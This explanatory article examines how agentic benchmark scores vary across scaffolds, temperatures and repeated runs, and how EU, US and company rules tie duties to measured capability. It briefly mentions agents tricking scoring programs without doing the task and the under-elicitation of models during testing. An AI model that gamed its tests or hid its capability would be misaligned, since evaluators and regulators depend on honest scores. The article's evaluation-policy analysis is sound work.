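# How Much Agentic Capability Scores Vary, and What That Means When Laws Depend on Them

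## What is an agentic capability score?

An agentic capability score is a number that summarises how well an AI model carries out tasks as an agent. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it take many steps, use tools and see the results. A language model on its own only produces text, but with the right software it can search a folder of code, edit a file, run a program, read the error message and try again. The score usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and is most often the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

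Developers publish these scores when they release models, and researchers use them to track progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that many developers of the most advanced models had also committed to using measured capabilities to decide which precautions a model needs. Some laws and proposals now attach legal duties to such measurements. A score depends on the model, the software around it and the conditions of the test, and it can move when any of them changes, but these uses treat it as a fact about the model alone.

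### One task, from instruction to verdict

SWE-bench, for example, is a widely used benchmark of programming ability. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 tasks based on real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source projects. Most current results use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of experienced software engineers.

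One of the 500 comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user reported that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. This happens because two pieces of code check usernames against patterns ending in `$`, which allows a final line break. The repair is to replace `$` with `\Z`, which doesn't allow one. The agent receives the text of the complaint and a copy of the project from before the repair. Finding the right place to make the change is often a large part of the work, because the projects in the original benchmark average about 438,000 lines of code, and the human programmers' repairs changed only about 33.

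To work on the problem, the model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs it in a loop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also calls this an agent harness. The scaffold first sends the model a context containing general instructions and the complaint. The model responds with some reasoning and a tool call, a request in an agreed format for an action, such as searching the project for the word "username". The scaffold runs the search in the environment, the sealed-off computer that holds the project, and adds the result to the context. The model receives the longer context and responds again. Over the next few steps, it might open a file, change a line, and run a test to see whether the change worked. The loop continues until the model stops or hits a limit.

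Even modest tasks take many turns of this loop. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its totals work out to about 31 tool calls and 426,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The scaffolds never deleted anything from the context, so a mistake at the third step was still part of the model's input at the thirtieth.

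The marking is automatic. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests, both hidden from the model. One set fails on the original code and passes once the problem is properly fixed. The other passes before the fix and should still pass after it, which catches an agent that breaks something else while making the repair. The agent passes the task only if every test passes, so an agent that corrected only one of Django's two username patterns would fail. The agent's own account of its work doesn't count. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the marker checks whether the reservation is in the database.

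### From several hundred verdicts to one number

A run is one attempt at one task, and a benchmark run is one attempt at every task in the benchmark. An agent that passes 300 of 500 tasks in a benchmark run scores 60 percent, and each task passed adds 0.2 percentage points.

The usual name for this score is pass@1, the probability that the agent solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over the tasks. The name promises slightly more than the usual procedure delivers. An agent may solve one task nine times in ten and another five times in ten. A single attempt at each yields only a pass or a fail, so a lucky pass on the second task looks exactly like a typical pass on the first. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that most researchers nonetheless attempt each task once and report the share that succeeded. That share is an estimate of pass@1, and a second benchmark run would usually give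 a different one. (Related measures, pass@k and pass^k, ask whether at least one of several attempts succeeds, or all of them.)

A percentage also depends on how hard the tasks are, which makes it awkward for tracking progress over many years. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, explained that tasks in an ordinary benchmark tend to be similarly difficult. Models' scores therefore start near the bottom and climb to the top, and researchers have to compare benchmarks by intuition. METR instead measured difficulty by how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues used tasks that ranged from identifying a certain type of file by its name (3 seconds), through fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (9 minutes), to making a financial testing program run thirty times faster (8 hours). For most tasks, they paid skilled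 professionals to do the same work and timed them.

Agents do well on the short tasks and worse on the long ones. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so this is not how long GPT-5 itself works. Its success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

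METR has had to keep extending the range of its measurements. By May 2026, it warned that its set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out that November with tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

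### What the tester decides

Producing either kind of score involves many decisions. Scores vary partly because testers make these decisions differently, although one tester could write them down and another could copy them. Scores also vary by chance, even when the same test is repeated with nothing changed.

| Part of the test | What the tester settles | What can vary by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | How much randomness goes into the model's choice of words | The words that come out |
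| Prompt | The wording of the instructions | Nothing |
| Scaffold | The loop, the memory, the handling of errors | Nothing in its design |
| Tools | Which ones the agent may use | Their timing and some of their replies |
| Machine resources | The processors and memory available | How busy the machine is |
| Time and token limits | When to cut an attempt off | Whether a slow attempt just makes it |
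| Number of attempts | How many runs per task, and how to combine them | Nothing |
| Scoring | The tests, the pass mark, the treatment of cheating | The verdicts, if another model does the marking |

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one. Temperature is a sampling setting that controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent can still act differently from one attempt to the next at this setting, although in theory it should do the same thing every time. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they split up the work or process several requests together, and a tiny difference can change which token the software picks. Once two attempts differ by one token, each continues from different text.

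The decisions matter at least as much, as early results showed. When Jimenez and colleagues tested Claude 2 in 2023, they used a simple search program to choose which files to show it, rather than letting it explore the project, and it solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. When they gave the same model the files that the human programmer had edited, it solved 4.8 percent.

Testers who want to know what a model can do at its best therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability before or during a test. METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks. Its staff choose a scaffold that suits the model and fix failures that seem unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write during one attempt.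 They also look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program without doing the task. People review the suspicious runs and may change the scores. These steps are sensible, but nearly all of them involve judgement, so two competent teams could do them differently.

### Random error and systematic error

Suppose a tester runs the same agent on a benchmark five times, changing nothing between runs, and gets scores of 58, 58, 60, 62 and 62 percent. The average is 60. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from that average. To calculate it, the tester squares each score's distance from the average, which gives 4, 4, 0, 4 and 4. The tester then adds the squares to get 16, divides by one less than the number of runs to get 4, and takes the square root to get a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

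The average varies less than the score from a single run because high and low runs partly cancel out. Its uncertainty is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here about 0.9 points. The tester can use this to compute a confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate over many repetitions. With five runs, the 95 percent interval extends about 2.8 times the uncertainty to each side, from 57.5 to 62.5. Twenty runs with the same spread would narrow it to between 59.1 and 60.9. Both intervals apply only to these 500 tasks. A different 500 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different average, and statisticians treat that task-sampling error separately.

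Real benchmarks behave much like this. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of how to evaluate coding agents, reports that five runs of one setup scored an average of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time and failed one every time. It passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others, and most of the variation in the overall score came from whether it completed such borderline cases.

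This sort of variation is random error. Averaging over more runs reduces it, but detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that a tester needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement in pass@1 and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

Systematic error shifts the score of every run in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. OpenAI found much of it in SWE-bench Verified. One task asks for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name will fail every time. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of its models could not solve consistently and judged at least 59.4 percent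 of them (82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark) materially flawed. Another systematic error raises scores, because the tasks and their solutions are public and some were in models' training data. Given only the identification number of the Django username task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

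Time horizons can have the same problem because they depend on estimates of how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a consistent error in those estimates, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A tester's decisions also shift scores systematically, even when nobody has made a mistake. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a model specialised for programming, ten times at each of two temperature settings, with the same scaffold. It averaged 31.4 percent at temperature 1 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. More runs would make both averages more precise but leave them 11 points apart. Unlike scores from a faulty test, both are accurate for their respective setups.

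A difference of a few points may matter little to someone choosing between two programming assistants, but it can decide whether a legal duty applies when that duty begins at a cut-off score. Suppose the cut-off is 60 percent and a model would average 61 under a good scaffold, with the standard deviation of 2 points from the example above. If its scores follow a bell curve, a single benchmark run will fall below the cut-off about three times in ten, and the average of 16 runs will fall below it about once in forty. If the tester instead picks a weaker scaffold that lowers the model's average by 3 points, a single run will reach the cut-off about one time in six, and the average of 16 runs almost never will. The extra testing then makes it nearly certain that the duty will not apply to the model. Whether that is the wrong outcome depends on which scaffold the law requires, and if the law specifies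 only a number, whoever runs the test chooses the scaffold.

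## Which laws and proposals depend on measured capability?

No AI law in force in the European Union or California imposes a duty once a model reaches a specific autonomy score, whether measured in tasks passed or in hours of human work. Such cut-offs appear mostly in advice to regulators and in companies' own safety policies. Measured capability still matters in law because legislators have described in words the abilities that worry them and left others to choose the tests.

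Most of the laws use a trigger that is easier to establish than measured capability, most commonly the amount of computation a developer used to train a model. Anyone with the training records can work out that amount without running an agent. Other laws describe a capability, such as autonomy, or an expected harm, such as a number of deaths. A regulator can apply a described capability only after somebody has turned it into a test, and forecasts of harm usually rest partly on tests as well, so variation in scores affects these decisions indirectly.

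### How the EU AI Act draws the line

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on developers ("providers" in the Act) of general-purpose AI models that present "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. These developers must assess and reduce the risks from their models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists its powers in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation, fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have the model withdrawn or recalled.

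Under Article 51, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Evaluators are to establish high-impact capabilities with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act also uses training compute as a proxy for these capabilities, presuming that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The consolidated text of 27 July, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, keeps both the capability test and the 10^25 figure.

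In *Recital 111* of the Act, the legislators described training compute as one of several approximations for capability, and the best practice at the time. They wanted the compute threshold adjusted as algorithms and hardware improved, and supplemented with benchmarks that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk. The compute count includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, all of which happen before release. A better scaffold or a larger token budget does not add to the count, even if it greatly raises the model's agentic score.

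High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Because this threshold is relative, a model whose abilities stay constant can drop out of the category when stronger models appear. Applying the definition through a benchmark also means comparing two scores, each with its own error. If both scores have the standard deviation of 2 percentage points used in the earlier example, and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (√(2² + 2²)). The comparison is meaningless unless testers gave both models similar scaffolds and budgets.

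The European Commission has the power to change the compute threshold and add benchmarks, and it has mentioned both adjusting the value and introducing further thresholds. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

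Autonomy enters through the second route. When the Commission considers designating a model (deciding that it belongs in the category), it applies the criteria in Annex XIII. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a copy of the Act, reproduces seven:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
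- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it adapts to new ones, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users.

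The annex sets a number for business users but none for autonomy, and it does not rank the criteria. The European Commission has nonetheless stated that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. An agent's performance could therefore determine whether a model below the compute threshold carries the extra duties, although nobody has specified a benchmark, a scaffold or a passing score. The annex also treats tools as a property of the model, though in practice a tester or customer often supplies them.

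### Designation, rebuttal and reassessment

Article 52, which the 2026 consolidation also left unchanged, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. This procedure works better for compute than for benchmark scores, because a developer can predict the compute when it plans a training run, but nobody knows a score until someone runs the test. A developer that postponed a demanding evaluation, or ran it with a weak scaffold, might delay learning that its model met the requirement. The Commission can act on its own if it becomes aware of a model that a developer should have reported.

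With the notification, the developer may argue that its model meets the requirement but, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated", and the model then stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow the developer to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A low score therefore helps the developer, which is also likely to run the test.

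Below 10^25 there is no presumption, so the Commission needs its own grounds to designate a model under Annex XIII. An imprecise capability score is weak evidence for either side, so when measurement errors are large, a model will tend to keep the classification its training compute gave it. The compute threshold therefore matters more than its status as a provisional approximation suggests.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment, but no earlier than six months after the decision. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission maintains the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again. Better results from a rival would presumably count as new, because the category is defined relative to the most advanced models. It is much less clear whether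 a lower score from a second run of the original benchmark would count. Early errors could therefore last at least six months, during which the model also appears on the public list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must maintain.

### What the code of practice requires of tests

Once a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is in the category, its developer can follow the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Most of the relevant developers have signed it. Signatories must consider four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

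The code contains no numbers for these tiers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must write down their criteria beforehand so that they cannot relax them when a release is near. Two developers can therefore set different cut-offs for the same danger. The code also requires each developer to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, and lists under-elicitation as one source.

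The code covers testing in more detail than any of the American measures described below. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for instance by adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing power available during the test, or by fine-tuning the model. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant malicious users could manage, and must also match the conditions in which customers are likely to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds or tools. These standards are sensible for finding out what a model can do, but they describe an aim and leave the method to the developer.

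Evaluations must have "internal validity", which the glossary defines as results that are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. Developers may demonstrate this with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, or several runs under different conditions that vary parts such as the strength of the prompts. These methods are examples, so a developer could satisfy the requirement in another way, and no minimum number of runs applies. However, evaluation teams must receive enough computing power for re-runs and enough time, with 20 business days given as appropriate in most cases.

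The results go into a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, developers describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and how its scores compare across versions and test settings. They also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must update the report if further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use materially changes what the model can do and so undermines their case that its risks are acceptable. This is one of the few rules that treat capability as depending on the model's setup, which can change after release.

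Two exemptions in the code come closer to a strict capability trigger, meaning a rule that makes a duty depend on a measured level of capability. The first exempts signatories from the security commitments for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This rule includes no method for comparing the models. The second covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the process. Signatories can skip independent external evaluation for these models, among other things. To qualify, a model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error.

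The word "all" makes this condition harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a signatory compares two equally capable models on four benchmarks, and chance alone decides which model scores higher on each. Without any margin, the probability that the new model scores no higher on all four is only about one in sixteen. Signatories may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk, which makes the exemption easier to obtain, but they must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors, which makes it harder. The outcome for a borderline model therefore depends a good deal on how the signatory estimates those errors.

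### Compute and expected harm in the United States

American legislators have relied more on compute and on the size of possible disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework for catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of behaviour, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

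The compute and revenue figures do not depend on an agent's score, but the published framework must explain how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines the harm, while the company chooses the capability threshold and the test. Because the company must comply with the framework it has published, the threshold it chooses can have legal consequences.

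New York's RAISE Act similarly has triggers based on compute, company size and expected harm, with no score for autonomy. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

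At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, although Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. The framework applies to a described class, the leading models, and outsiders have little means of checking how a model qualifies. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

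The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further. According to the journalist Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it would require outside evaluators who meet standards or hold licences to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. He describes an assessment of expected harm and mentions no score at which a duty begins. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315).

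Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, has a narrower trigger for blocking a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury for more than 50 people. It would also have to show the court that the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic had been circulating the draft among lawmakers and has since promised to rewrite part of it.

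A trigger based on expected harm still has the measurement problem. The department's lawyers couldn't point to 50 deaths before a release, so they would need evidence of what the model could do, and some of that evidence would come from tests. Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. If the developer's lawyers presented a different result from a different scaffold, a judge would have to choose between the two results.

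The choice of evaluator also matters. Evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves, and the company under evaluation could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, as saying that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A cheap audit would probably leave out much of the careful elicitation, which takes weeks of staff time and many runs and can only make a capability finding more likely.

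Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, alongside compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The proposal gives a number for the length of the wait, but describes the capability that triggers it only by comparison with earlier models. To enforce it, a regulator would need to decide how much stronger a model must be, on which tests, and with how much allowance for error. As with the EU's definition, errors in both the new model's score and the earlier models' scores would affect the result.

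### Cut-offs with numbers

The most explicit proposal for turning the EU's wording into numbers is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. It proposes testing in stages. A developer first runs a model on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of questions with ten answer options each. If the model scores below 65 percent, testing stops and it does not count as having high-impact capabilities. The next thresholds are 40 percent on GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 45 percent on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH. The study presents these percentages as illustrative.

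Models that clear the hurdles receive a combined score. Hobbhahn and colleagues built it from the results of more than 30 models on the three benchmarks above and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They rescaled each benchmark so that its results had a comparable average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the four results that varies most between models. With each result written as a fraction, the score is 2.60 times MMLU-Pro, plus 3.27 times GPQA-diamond, plus 2.30 times MATH-level-5, plus 1.98 times HumanEval, minus 5.25.

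The cut-off is the score of a chosen reference model. The paper uses GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as an example, which gives a cut-off of 0.99. It leaves the actual choice to the authorities and recommends updating the benchmarks and cut-offs every six months. It also tests the method by removing individual benchmarks and models from the data, and concludes that the method is robust enough for practical use.

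That robustness applies to the weights, but a small change in one benchmark score can still move a borderline model across the cut-off. For example, a model that scores 68 percent on MMLU-Pro, 50 on GPQA-diamond, 48 on MATH-level-5 and 90 on HumanEval has a combined score of about 1.04, which is above the cut-off. If its GPQA-diamond score falls to 48 percent, its combined score falls to about 0.97, which is below the cut-off. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of two percentage points is about four answers.

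None of the four benchmarks tests an agent. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adding two that do: a fixed subset of 50 tasks from SWE-benchVerified and a smaller version of MLE-Bench, which covers machine-learning engineering. Each task in the SWE-bench subset is worth 2 percentage points. For the question-answering tests, they specify the prompt style, a temperature of 1, and either one run or the average of three. For the agent tests, they specify a scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool, but they don't specify how many runs to do.

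They argue that the scaffold need not be the best available, because the purpose is to compare models, not to find the most each can do. This is reasonable if a modest scaffold holds every model back about equally, but one that suits one developer's models better than another's will also change the ranking. They acknowledge that a developer could under-elicit an agent more easily than a question-answering model. They propose that the authority's result should prevail if the authority gets substantially better performance with the methods the developer claimed to use.

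Companies' safety policies are the other main source of numbers. In 2024, 16 AI companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. Many policies, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now have an "if-then" form, in which a company promises certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic has also published numerical criteria for particular tests in the documents that accompany its models, such as the *Claude Opus 4 system card* (2025). Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives a date for each cut-off.

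| Source and date | What it measures | Cut-off | Role of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2025 | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 65 percent | Below it, testing stops |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2025 | Science (GPQA-diamond) and mathematics (MATH-level-5) | 40 and 45 percent | Below them, testing stops |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2025 | Weighted score on four benchmarks | 0.99, the score of GPT-4o | Proposed line for high-impact capabilities |
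| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, October 2024 | Software engineering without human help | Tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | Checkpoint on the way to stronger precautions |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, October 2024 | Speed of AI progress | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | AI self-improvement | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | "Critical" level, at which development halts until safeguards are specified |
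| Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 system card*, May 2025 | Hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | Average pass rate above 50 percent over 10 runs | One indicator for the 2-to-8-hour checkpoint |

Only some of these cut-offs are test scores. The two for the speed of AI progress describe effects in the world, which no benchmark measures directly. A company has to infer those effects from tests, staff surveys and its own research output, which leaves more room for judgement than marking a set of tasks. Comparing actual scores with such cut-offs, including Anthropic's for AI research, is a separate calculation.

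The entry in hours resembles a time horizon but doesn't give the success rate that a time horizon needs. An agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks has a four-hour time horizon at a 50 percent success rate, but not at 80 percent. The system card's criterion is the most precise of the agent cut-offs because it specifies the tasks, the pass rate and the number of runs.

Nobody has yet settled how high such cut-offs should be. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals in early 2025 because it feared that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expected of them. One of its open questions was how to establish clear, measurable thresholds for the lowest level of capability that could enable serious harm. Without an answer, a regulator can measure a model's pass rate precisely and still have no firm reason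 to set the cut-off at 50 percent rather than 40 or 60.

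## How much does a score change when the test is repeated?

On SWE-bench Verified, an unchanged agent typically scores within 1 or 2 percentage points of its own average, but its best and worst scores across ten runs can be 6 points apart. The spread is usually wider on benchmarks with fewer tasks. Averaging more runs reduces this variation, but not the error that comes from testing on a limited sample of tasks.

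### The same agents, ten times each

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variance with three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training in programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model from the French company Mistral. The researchers ran each model in two scaffolds. Nano-agent is a minimal one they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym is a fuller one that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. They ran the benchmark on each of the six combinations ten times at each of two temperatures, the one recommended for the model and 0. Each run had 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

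| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature: average ± standard deviation | Best minus worst run | Temperature 0: average ± standard deviation | Best minus worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 2.2 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 3.6 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 3.6 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 3.2 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 5.0 | 22.3 ± 1.8 | 5.4 |
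| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 5.4 | 19.2 ± 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 4.8 | 35.4 ± 1.7 | 5.8 |

The widest gap belongs to Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, which scored 60.6 percent in one run and 66.6 percent in another. A developer who tested it once could honestly have published either number. (Its much lower scores in R2E-Gym are an effect of the scaffold, not of chance.)

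The gap between the best and worst scores is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. Ten draws from a bell curve span about three standard deviations on average, so standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points predict roughly the gaps in the table. The median standard deviation here is 1.5 points, though ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite another team's experiments on the same benchmark, which had a median standard deviation of 1.2 points.

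*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against assuming that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points applies everywhere, since it comes from one kind of task and only three models. None of those models was among the strongest of 2026.

### How identical runs come apart

Some of the variation is deliberate, because at any temperature above 0 the software draws each token using a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that this generator is an ordinary program. If it starts from the same number, called a seed, it makes the same draws, as long as the model, the context and the arithmetic are also the same.

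A language model's arithmetic often varies between runs, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its parts are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds the answer to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 then gives 1.01. A language model performs vast numbers of additions for each token, and the chips that run it split them up in different ways.

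These errors are harmless when one token is far more probable than the rest, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. At temperature 0 the model picks the most probable token, so the two answers continued with different words.

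Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests a computer processes together). In a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but only 1.04 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Much of the difference is due to test size, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME 2024 and 0.12 points on the larger set.

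*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the same prompt can produce different tokens alone and in a batch, because the software changes the order in which it adds numbers to suit the size of the job. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, concludes that hosted models vary at temperature 0 mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size. People testing a hosted model can't control the batch, so an agent's score can depend on how many other people are using the server.

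Engineers can write software whose sums don't depend on the batch, but it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent, compared with 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring batch-independent sums could cut the whole batch's output by 56 percent, and suggests that this may be why operators mostly use such software for debugging and verification.

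Perfect repeatability would not make a score more accurate. A regulator who insisted on it could get the same wrong number every time, because each run would repeat the same lucky or unlucky draw. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the seed or lowering the temperature brittle because it works only for exactly the same model.

An agent's score can also vary because its environment changes. If a web page changes or a database times out, the agent's next step starts from different information. SWE-bench prevents most of this by isolating the project, but tests with live web search cannot. Using another model to grade the work adds more noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use images and tools, a model graded the same recorded attempts three times. The grading alone produced standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points in two agents'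 scores. The standard deviations for full reruns were similar, at 1.21 and 0.70 points.

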